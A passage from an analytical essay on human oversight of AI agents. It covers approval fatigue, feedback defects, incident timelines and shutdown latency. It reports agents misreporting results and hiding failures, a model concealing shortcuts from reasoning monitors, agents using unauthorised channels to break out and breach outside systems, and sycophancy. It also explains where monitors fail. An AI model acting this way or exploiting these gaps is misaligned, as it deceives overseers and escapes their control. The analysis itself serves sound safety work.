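The fall from 17% to 5% looks like declining vigilance, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The 17% is more worrying because it means that even early on, about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Rest breaks alone could not have fixed this kind of oversight.

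The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15%. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Commands that got past the check seem to have been hard for people to catch too. Adding a tester to the check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

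The testers were working on someone else's code and had nothing to lose if it broke. An engineer responsible for real customer records might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and the testers still did badly. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The 13.6% is therefore a fair estimate for people with little at stake answering prompts about someone else's project. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the experiment did not test reviewers doing that.

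### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because most of the commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to say no. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when the user is thinking about what they want, while permission prompts repeatedly interrupt them with lines of code. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions, however, since a user can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different one.

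Many people stop answering prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the instructions an agent gives directly to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had approved everything automatically. Such reports leave out sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, so they can't show how risky it is per session.

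People's own accounts are more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

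Some evidence suggests the same drift also occurs outside permission prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their 11,429 reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

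Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely as before. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. The agents received updates during the study and nobody measured the quality of their code, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more of it.

### Does oversight weaken or change form?

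Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) makes the best case that oversight changes form as users gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each action in advance, as beginners do, to watching the work as it happens.

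That is plausible, and it fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. But a higher interruption rate does not show that people are catching more danger. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, so the rate would rise with automatic approval even if users paid no more attention than before. An automatically approved turn can also contain far more actions, so interrupting 9% of turns may mean fewer interruptions per action. People who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the product, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of users.

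People seem to interrupt Claude mostly to steer the work towards a better result, though some of their corrections may have prevented harm. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Inside Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled, so those users may well have intervened less because they had less to fix.

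Oversight therefore seems to shift from approving actions in advance to watching them and checking the results. This is sensible for most actions, because the user can undo them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public API appeared irreversible. For those actions, watching and checking afterwards are poor substitutes for refusal, and an engineer who has switched off the approval prompts can no longer refuse them in advance.

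### Catching a rare event

Signal detection theory describes how well someone picks out rare signals from a lot of noise. Applying it to an overseer requires three numbers: the share of dangerous commands the overseer stops (the hit rate), the share of safe commands they stop (the false-stop rate), and the share of all commands that are dangerous (the base rate).

In the theory, the overseer judges how suspicious each command looks and stops those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous commands but also stops more safe ones. To catch more dangerous commands without stopping more safe ones, the overseer has to tell the two apart more reliably, which takes better information, more skill or closer attention.

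Suppose an agent produces 2,000 prompts in a month and two of them are dangerous. If an overseer has the testers' hit rate of 13.6% and the two decisions are independent, the chance of catching both is about 1.8% (0.136 × 0.136) and the chance of missing both is about 75% (0.864 × 0.864). If both prompts come late in long sessions, where the hit rate was about 5%, the chance of catching both drops to about one in 400.

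A more suspicious overseer would catch more dangerous commands but would also stop many more safe ones. Users in everyday work reject about 3% of prompts, which serves as a rough false-stop rate. At that rate, the overseer stops about 60 safe commands over the month and, on average, 0.27 dangerous ones, so only about one stop in 220 is justified. The standard version of the theory assumes that the suspicion scores of safe and dangerous commands follow two bell curves of equal width. If so, an overseer who lowered their threshold enough to catch half the dangerous commands would also stop about 22% of the safe ones, or some 430 a month. Few engineers would keep that up for long, and few managers would allow it.

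Because dangerous prompts are rare, overseers also come to believe, wrongly, that reading each one isn't worth the time. An overseer who clicks "allow" without reading is right 999 times in 1,000, and most weeks nothing happens to suggest that reading would have been better. Yet with the $500,000 loss from the earlier example, the average loss is $500 per prompt, and half a minute of careful reading is worthwhile even if it prevents only a small part of that.

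People caught more in two smaller experiments where danger was common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers with a plain prompt refused 45% of the requests that broke the instructions. The people and tasks differed too much for a clean comparison with the testers' 13.6%, but the pattern is what one would expect if people look harder when they keep finding problems. It also suggests that an experiment full of dangerous requests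 will overstate how well an overseer does at work.

### When asking more often is less safe

If attention runs out, then a prompt about a harmless command has a cost, because it uses up attention that a dangerous one will need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews. After that, reliability *r* falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%:

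*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far. Turan combined the reviewer with an automated guard that gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and refers the rest to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through if the guard doesn't refer it or the reviewer is too tired to catch it. When the guard refers more actions, it misses fewer dangerous ones, but the reviewer gets more tired and misses more.

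With the reviewer's capacity *C* set at 25, the system did best when it referred 64% of actions to the reviewer, though 42% of the dangerous actions still got through. When it referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. With twice the reviewer capacity, the system did best when it referred 72% of actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when it referred everything. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among dozens of routine requests.

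These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says the result follows from that assumption. It is also unclear which actions count as dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles, it called 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 safe as the pragmatic one.

The testers' hit rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, which allows a rough check. Suppose a company currently asks a reviewer about all 2,000 commands, and the reviewer's hit rate is 5% for nearly all the dangerous ones. If the company instead asked about few enough commands to keep the hit rate at 17%, it would catch more dangerous commands overall as long as those prompts included more than 5/17, or about 30%, of them. Even a mediocre filter could manage that. But the company would still catch only 17% with a perfect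 filter, so cutting prompts is worth doing but far from enough.

The limited evidence from people does not show even that gain. In one version of Yan's experiment, an AI model handled eight harmless actions itself and referred ten to participants, including all seven that overstepped. Participants blocked 54% of those seven, slightly less than the 60% for people who had to decide on all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about a full working day. But it suggests that shortening the list of prompts will not by itself make people read them.

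### Remedies and what they cost

**Fewer and better-placed prompts.** A company can ask once about a plan or a batch of work and reserve individual prompts for actions that are hard to reverse. It can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. However, any dangerous action that the company didn't reserve for a prompt then runs without one. Sandboxes also need upkeep, since someone has to configure each new capability, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that anything needing access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

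**Rules set in advance.** Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide beforehand which kinds of consequence they will accept. A third group in Yan's experiment set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action separately. When prompted about an action that overstepped, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the people without rules.

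Participants may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan could not isolate the cause, and part of this group joined after random assignment had ended. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that people protect themselves better when they write their own rules. The "never" rules improved safety most, but participants chose few of them.

**Showing the consequence at the prompt.** Hossain and colleagues tried showing people more information when they decided whether to approve an agent's request. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Participants approved 55.0% of the requests that broke the user's instructions with a plain prompt, and 24.2% with a display that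 repeated the instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps.

They also refused more good requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%. This extra caution explains only part of the improvement. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would have raised the hit rate from 45% to about 57%, but participants reached 76%. The display seems to have also helped them tell good requests from bad.

It also doubled the median decision time, from 16 seconds to 33. Reviewing 2,000 prompts would take about eighteen hours instead of nine, so a company could use it only for a selected few. Most of the gain came from having the facts. People who got the same facts as a plain chronological log approved 32.5% of the bad requests, and with 20 people per group, the further improvement to 24.2% could be chance. Automation bias will also lead reviewers to accept a summary that is wrong, which is why Hossain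 and colleagues link each statement to the events behind it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that warnings work best when they interrupt people and are easy to verify.

**Automated blocking** has the best numbers, including the 89% in the experiment with testers. Anthropic also ran an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped during employees' work, and it missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The table applies these rates to the month with 2,000 commands, two of them dangerous. The figures are rough because the rates come from different sets of commands.

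| | Dangerous commands stopped | Safe commands stopped | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the prompt (13.6% and 3%) | 0.27 of 2 | about 60 | about 1 in 220 |
| Automated check (83% and 0.4%) | 1.7 of 2 | about 8 | about 1 in 6 |

The last column suggests that the engineer would be more useful if the check referred the actions it blocked to them. They would see about ten prompts a month, one or two of them dangerous, and could spend several minutes on each. But in auto mode, Claude usually looks for a safer route after a block, and the user hears about it only if that fails. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user then has to judge a session that is already going badly, after a long time without reviewing anything, much like the situation Bainbridge described.

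In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said, such as a request to "clean up", as permission for it. An attentive user would know what they had meant, so a person is still better placed to make some decisions. Anthropic accepts that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The testers' results suggest that few people are this careful, but the engineer responsible for a production database ought to be.

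**Support for the overseer's attention and skill.** Mitchell and colleagues list many measures that address different causes of mistaken approval. To counter automation bias, a reviewer can record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. For example, the engineer might write down whether the next batch should delete anything before opening the request. Breaks, shifts and rotation help with declining vigilance, and regular work without the agent maintains skills. All of these measures take staff time, which the company hoped to save by using an agent. There is also early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. The paper is a position paper, so it relies on research into each measure separately, much of it from before AI agents.

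Companies can also monitor overseers by checking whether they spend less time on each review while their approval rates stay high. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people adapt their behavior to what is measured. Review time is also easy to misread. Among the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed, the median response time rose from 3.9 hours in earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in later ones, probably because requests waited longer in a queue, even though the reviewers commented less.

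The company can test its overseers more directly by occasionally slipping a fake dangerous command into the prompts and seeing whether the engineer refuses it, much as the vendor did with the 1,053 testers. This measures how often its own overseers catch dangerous commands on its own systems, which no published figure can show. Adding 20 fakes to the 2,000 prompts also means that about one prompt in 90 deserves a refusal instead of one in 1,000, which gives the engineer a reason to keep reading. The company must make sure that a fake can't run if someone approves it. There is also a risk that an engineer who has seen a dozen fakes may mistake the agent's real command to delete the customer table for another test and refuse it without telling anyone.

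## What the overseer can and cannot see

An engineer can read every prompt carefully and still let a dangerous agent run, because nothing on the screen shows a reason to stop it. In Thomas's scheme this is a class 2 scenario, a wrong decision based on bad feedback. Paying closer attention would not help, since any sensible person with the same screen would make the same choice.

The duty engineer sees log entries, alerts, charts or messages from the agent, and has to build a process model from these without directly seeing records disappear from the database.

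### Six defects

Feedback can be missing. Suppose somebody excluded the billing table from monitoring last year because its alerts were a nuisance. When the agent starts deleting billing records, no alert appears, so the engineer assumes the conversion is going well and doesn't pause the agent [H-1]. Carlucci and colleagues note similar exclusions, for particular categories of code, in companies' public descriptions of their monitoring. They also describe how a company could drift into more of them by retiring rules that have never caught anything. A rule against mass deletion might not be triggered for years before it is needed.

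Information can also reach the overseer but be impossible to find in time. Mitchell and colleagues write that an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks and the inputs it gives them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules, and its outputs. All of this appears quickly and in several places, and some of it changes or disappears. If the only line that names the production database is the 3,000th in the log, the engineer keeps believing that the agent is working on a test copy and does not pause it [H-1]. Taken strictly, Thomas's rule puts this in class 1, because the log did contain the true state. But the repair is the same as for class 2, because someone still has to get that line to the top of the screen.

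Stale feedback was correct when the software recorded it but is out of date when the engineer reads it, and it can lead to almost any unsafe control action. A progress page that refreshes every ten minutes may show the agent working on the customer table after it has moved to another one, so the engineer does not pause it [H-1]. Or an alert about deletions may sit in a queue while the agent restores the records, and the engineer then pauses it halfway through the next batch, which has nothing wrong with it [H-3]. Carlucci and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they monitor their internal agents after a session ends. A warning about an agent's code can therefore arrive after the company has merged it. Showing the time of each reading next to it would at least let the engineer see how old it is.

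A signal is ambiguous if it fits both a healthy run and a dangerous one. A conversion deletes old-format records as it goes, so the engineer can learn very little from a spike in deletions. Most engineers will assume the run is healthy, which is nearly always correct, and will fail to pause it when it is dangerous [H-1]. A more easily alarmed engineer will stop a healthy run instead [H-3]. More deletion alerts won't resolve the ambiguity, but it would help to count, after each batch, how many new records the agent wrote to replace the old ones. A conversion that deletes 500 records should also write 500 new ones, so if there are none, the data looks lost.

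An agent can give false feedback without intending to deceive. It may report that last night's backup is good when the check it ran had failed. The engineer then believes that any mistake is reversible, waits to see where a strange run of deletions is going, and pauses the agent too late [H-1]. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents that misreport what their tools returned or name tools that don't exist. One study they cite found that efforts to improve models' reasoning made the problem worse, so a more capable agent will not necessarily report more accurately.

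Finally, feedback can be accurate but leave out the hazard. The engineer's screen shows that the servers are up, there are no errors, 60% of the table is in the new format and every test passes, while the agent is copying customer records to a public site. Nothing on the screen gives the engineer a reason to shut the agent down [H-2]. Barrett and colleagues observe that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard, so a display that tracks malfunctions may show nothing wrong.

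### Good numbers and uneasy testers

An older case from OpenAI shows the same defect, although the overseers there were deciding whether to release a model, not whether to stop an agent mid-task. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that its standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy before launch, so it relied on the evaluation and trial results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

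The trial scores were probably accurate, but people tend to like being agreed with, so the model's excessive agreement could have raised them. Training for the update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, so training and the trial could both miss the problem for partly the same reason. The testers were right to be uneasy, but their concerns were too vague to outweigh the other evidence.

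OpenAI promised to block future launches over such impressions even when the metrics look good. That is reasonable for a release that can wait a week, but as a general rule it could hold up many good updates, because testers are presumably uneasy about plenty that turn out fine. Asking the testers what bothered them and writing a test for it before deciding would cause fewer needless delays.

### Feedback written by the agent

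The agent's own report is often the most readable thing on the engineer's screen. It is in plain language and covers what the engineer wants to know. But it repeats any mistake the agent has made, such as taking the live database for a test copy.

A report can mislead even when the evidence is attached. When an agent submits a code change with an explanation, the reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, then checks that the code does what the explanation describes. The reviewer gives less thought to whether the code should do that. Carlucci and colleagues call this rationale-anchored review, and they stress that time pressure does not explain it, since even careful reviewers are anchored.

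Suppose the coding agent asks to run a command and explains that it removes 4,312 leftover test rows. A careful engineer confirms that the command would remove exactly 4,312 rows and clicks "allow". The engineer checked only the number, because the explanation included one, but the rows belong to real customers. The approval resumes an agent that is about to delete live records [H-1].

Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from public descriptions of how companies review agents' work, and say only operational data could show how strong it is. The psychology behind it has more support. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often when they saw it before forming their own. So the effect is likely, but nobody yet knows how many bad changes reviewers approve because of it. A company could show reviewers the task and the code first and the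 explanation afterwards, but that would slow them down, because a good explanation makes code easier to follow.

A summary also leaves things out. "Converted 98% of customer records" may be true of a run in which the agent dropped the other 2%. Where several agents share a job, one agent's summary becomes another's input, and Mitchell and colleagues note that failures arise when an agent does not pass on what the next one needs. An engineer who reads only the last summary can't tell what the earlier ones left out. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that some agents' reports conceal failures, and that the reasoning an agent writes down does not always reflect what drove its actions.

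Plans have a similar weakness. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. But the coding agent writes its plan before it has worked with the data. If it then finds thousands of duplicate customer records and decides to clean them up, an engineer relying on the plan has no reason to expect deletions on that scale.

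The tests may not be independent of the agent either. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent adds code, tests and documentation to a company's codebase, then reads that codebase as context for its next task. Over months, the baseline that reviewers use to recognise abnormal work comes to reflect the agent's judgements. If the agent habitually treats a customer with no address as a duplicate and deletes the record, its tests will require the deletion, and the engineer will see them pass.

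### Corrections that damage the feedback

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. After the incident of July 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced significantly more computing power for this monitoring. Such monitoring can warn the overseer early, as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

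*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, making that reasoning less useful to overseers. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the correction was working very well.

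In the overseer's table, this is a correction given when it should not be. The UCA would be that the developer penalises shortcuts in the agent's written reasoning while relying on that reasoning to find them. The developer could instead leave the reasoning alone and penalise shortcuts only where the agent's actions reveal them. The developer would then have to tolerate alarming text and do the harder work of finding shortcuts in the actions. But a developer may not notice when the written reasoning stops revealing shortcuts, so it makes sense to be careful with it.

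A duty engineer can make a smaller version of the same mistake without training the agent. Tired of long reports, the engineer tells the agent to leave out minor warnings. The agent complies, and its next report doesn't mention that it skipped the backup check.

### Who knew what in July 2026

The defects described so far occur between one engineer and one agent. In a large incident, different people have different information, and those who can stop the agents may not have the information they need to decide whether to.

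In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their ability to find security flaws. The timeline draws on OpenAI's account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an unauthorised message channel, and some forbidden internet access | |
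| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to agents using the channel; on-call staff decide the evaluation need not stop | |
| 5 July | The company opens a security incident after an outage; the leaders in charge are unaware of the message channel; evaluations later resume | |
| 13 to 16 July | | Staff detect and contain an intrusion by an AI agent system, and publish the news without knowing which model was behind it |
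| 19 July | An alert starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping evaluation runs | |
| 20 July | Investigators connect their own agents to the intrusion | |
| 21 July | The company discloses its part publicly | By now Hugging Face knows the source |

By 5 July, two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message channel, but this feedback had not reached the leaders handling the incident. They repaired the affected service and let the evaluations resume, which was sensible given how they understood the problem. OpenAI says nobody had yet understood what the agents' communication meant for containing them.

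The decision of 27 June is harder to classify. The alert was accurate and the responders correctly traced it to agents, so by Thomas's rule it belongs in class 1. But they still had to judge how serious it was, and the signal may well have been ambiguous. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it at first understood even the July break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. An overseer who sees a security problem may repair the system that the agents got through instead of stopping the agents.

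In its technical report, quoted by Sabin, OpenAI concedes with hindsight that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That is fair, but the alerts that mattered are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. To judge the on-call staff, we would need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms.

In Ashby's terms, the company that observed the harm was not the one that could control the agents. According to OpenAI's first statement, published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own servers when OpenAI's teams got in touch. But Hugging Face could not shut down the agents and did not know whose they were. OpenAI could shut them down, but it did not know that its agents were behind the intrusion until 20 July, four days after news of the intrusion became public.

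### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, another set of OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that the government agency Services Australia runs. The people responsible for the portal found out much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

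The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that officials were furious at the delay.

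The government waited 83 days for the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach in its own records and another 29 to tell the agency. Better monitoring might have shortened the search through old runs, but it would not have shortened the four-week delay after OpenAI's security team had written the incident down. To shorten that delay, the company needed a rule about whom to tell and by when.

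OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. But Services Australia could not repair a weakness it did not know about, and its staff confirmed the weakness only on 15 September. Leaving the vulnerable portal in service was an unsafe control action, though a reasonable one, since nobody had told the agency that anything was wrong.

### What better feedback can do

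For the coding agent, the obvious improvement is a log that the agent doesn't write. The database can record each deletion and the table it came from. If the agent cannot alter that log, the engineer can check the agent's reports against it. This works well against false reports but helps less with ambiguity, since an accurate record of a deletion does not establish that the deletion was wrong.

Overseers may also have too much to read. Hugging Face's record of the July intrusion contained more than 17,000 events, and the company used AI to analyse them in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack material. It then ran an openly available model on its own machines, and it advises other companies to have one ready before they need it. An engineer who relies on such a tool is still reading a summary. Having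 a system other than the agent write the summary is an improvement, but the engineer still needs to be able to open the entries behind it.

Overseers should therefore have unfiltered access to the raw records, even if they rarely read them, and so should some people outside the company. By arrangement with OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the July incident independently and published their own report. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop must be based. Carlucci and colleagues worry that detailed monitoring data could help an attacker, so they would publish only aggregate figures and show the rest to an appointed auditor in confidence. The coding agent's logs would also contain customer data, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak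 [H-2].

Old records are valuable partly because investigators can search them for things nobody was looking for at the time. After the July incident, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, ran them over earlier training records, and found that some of those behaviours had been increasing. Monitors tuned this way should be good at spotting a repeat of the same incident, but it is less clear how well they would detect a different one. They can also go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues point out that as soon as a company installs a new model, it may behave differently from the one the monitors were set up for. A company should therefore retest its monitors with every new model, for instance by planting behaviour that they ought to catch.

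Reports, plans and written reasoning all depend on what the agent writes. Interpretability research tries to avoid this dependence by studying the activity inside the model's neural network. One approach translates that activity into readable text, which might reveal a model's shortcuts even if a penalty has taught it to stop mentioning them.

Making such a tool the main defence would be risky, though. A translation can read well and still be wrong, and an engineer on duty has little to check it against. A log entry about a deleted record is much easier to verify. The translation also describes the agent rather than the database. It might show that the agent believes it is working on a test copy, which would be very useful, but only if the engineer knows that the database is not a test copy.

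The engineer would therefore do best with several sources, and software can compare some of them automatically. If the agent reports that it has deleted 4,312 test rows, but the database has logged 4,312 deletions from the live customer table, the software can pause the agent and show the engineer both records, without working out whether the agent was mistaken or hiding something. This only works for claims that can be checked against a log, so the company should make the agent report table names and row counts, not just that the clean-up went well.

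## When the stop comes too late

One entry in the coding agent's table is a pause that comes only after the agent has deleted records outside its task. The company needs a time limit to turn that entry into a requirement, and the limit depends on when the damage becomes permanent. If last night's backup holds the deleted records, the company can restore them with some work even when the pause comes ten minutes after the first deletion. But a pause can't undo the disclosure if the agent has put customer records on a public site, even if it comes one second later.

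In this section, a stop is late if it takes effect after some harm can no longer be undone. The published tables mostly set the cutoff earlier, at the first harmful output. That is a sensible way to define a hazard, but it doesn't give engineers a target in seconds.

The deadline can vary even within one table. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes 500 customer records, 20 of them for customers who signed up after the last backup. The company can restore the other 480 until it overwrites that backup, perhaps a week later. For the 20 new records, the deadline passes when the agent deletes them, unless the database keeps a log of changes made since the backup.

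Some harms have no clear deadline for stopping them. In their literature review, Barrett and colleagues note that researchers distinguish sudden losses of control from ones that build up over years. A company that gives its agents a little more work each month may eventually lose the staff who could take it back, with nothing to alert the company when that happens. A time limit in seconds helps with agents that delete, publish or spend, but not with this gradual loss of control.

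### Five delays that add up

After the agent's first harmful action, five things take time:

- **Detection:** a signal reaches someone who can act on it.
- **Interpretation:** that person works out that the signal calls for a stop.
- **Authorisation:** whoever has the authority agrees to the stop.
- **Delivery:** the command travels to the agent.
- **Effect:** the harmful activity actually ends.

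The stop is in time if

*t*(detection) + *t*(interpretation) + *t*(authorisation) + *t*(delivery) + *t*(effect) < *T*

where *T* is the time from the first harmful action to the moment the harm becomes permanent.

Carlucci and colleagues set a similar requirement in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, that the delay in oversight "must be shorter than the AI system's operational velocity". A time can't be shorter than a speed, so they presumably mean that an overseer should be able to step in before the agent's next safety-relevant action. That is much stricter than necessary when the company can undo the action, and not strict enough when a single action does permanent harm.

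Carlucci and colleagues, drawing on AI companies' public documents, put the delay before a person reviews a flagged session at about 30 minutes. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 900 actions in that time. The 30 minutes start only when the interaction ends, so an agent that goes wrong at the start of an hour-long run can take 1,800 actions before then, and 900 more in its next task before anyone looks. Many agents can also run at once. Perez puts the number involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident at roughly 1,200. At the same rate, that many agents would take over a million actions in half an hour.

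The table shows what a company could gain by shortening each stage. Only the 30-minute figure comes from a source; the other times are invented but plausible.

| Stage | Review after the session | Live monitoring | Live monitoring, no approval needed | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 min | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interpretation | 3 min | 3 min | 3 min | none |
| Authorisation | 5 min | 5 min | none | none |
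| Delivery | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Effect | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| **Total** | 38 min 15 s | 8 min 25 s | 3 min 25 s | 25 s |
| **Actions in that time** | about 1,150 | about 250 | about 100 | about 12 |

It helps to shorten the longest stage, which is detection at first, then authorisation, and then interpretation as the company improves. A faster kill switch would save at most 15 seconds in any column, although people usually picture the switch when they talk about stopping an AI.

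Whether any of this is fast enough depends on *T*. If the backup lasts a week, all four columns are fast enough. If the harm becomes permanent after five minutes, only the last two are. If the agent is posting customer records, none of them is, because the first post is already permanent. *T* is then zero, and no stop that begins with a harmful action can meet that deadline, so the company has to check or hold that kind of action before it happens.

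People can't close the gap by reading faster. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took 16 seconds even over a plain prompt, and at this pace an agent would take eight more actions in that time. A company can at least use drills to measure its own delays, and Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors check this "alert-to-intervention latency". Some drills should take place at night, because an average over office hours is a poor guide to how quickly an engineer will respond when an alert wakes them at three in the morning.

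### When the agent has stopped but the harm hasn't

The last stage, effect, is easy to underestimate. Carlucci and colleagues describe harmful output that automated systems have already picked up before the kill command arrives. Suppose the coding agent writes wrong addresses into the customer table, and another program copies the table to billing and shipping every ten minutes. If an engineer stops the agent after twelve minutes, the shipping system still prints labels with the wrong addresses. The stop would have to take effect before the copy to prevent this, so *T* is at most ten minutes, however long the company keeps its backups.

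The company could also stop the copying, but then the engineer has to know which programs read the table and be able to pause them, and may cut off departments that were getting good data. It is easier to have the copying program wait until a batch has passed its checks. This makes the deadline later, but the addresses in the shipping system will be slightly older.

A background job that the agent started, such as one that deletes old-format records, can also keep running after a shutdown. Carlucci and colleagues add that the software may have moved the agent to a different machine, so that the command goes to the old one, and that some shutdowns wait for the agent to finish cleaning up, which an unresponsive agent never does. In all three cases, the delivery time could be short and the time to effect very long. The engineer should therefore time the stop until the database logs show no more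 changes, rather than until the screen shows "stopped".

### When waiting makes sense

Delaying a stop can be reasonable. An engineer who watches for another few minutes may learn that the agent is fine and avoid an unnecessary stop. But if the agent isn't fine, the damage grows while the engineer watches.

Suppose the engineer needs *t* minutes to find out for certain. The agent is dangerous with probability *p*, and if so it does *h* dollars of permanent harm a minute. A stop costs *C*. Stopping now costs *C* whatever the truth is. Waiting costs *p*(*ht* + *C*) on average, because an engineer who finds that the agent is dangerous will stop it anyway, after *t* minutes of harm. Waiting is the cheaper choice when

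*p* × *h* × *t* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

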